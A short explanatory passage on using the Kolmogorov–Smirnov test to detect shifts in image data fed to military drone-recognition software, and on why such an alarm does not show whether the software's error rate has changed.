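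Some monitors need no labels. Steier and colleagues recommend one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a measurement such as image brightness. It calculates the share of each sample at or below every possible value and reports the largest difference between the two shares. With 1,000 independent images from peacetime and 1,000 from the front, a difference above about six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Consecutive video frames aren't independent, so they would trigger far too many alarms.

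Such an alarm means that the images have changed, but not that the software is making more errors. Snow could change the brightness of every frame without hiding a single tank. The monitor would also give no warning if the tanks in a field were destroyed but the images stayed much the same, even though the software might now mistake wrecks for working tanks. An army would learn of that error only by checking what its drones had hit.
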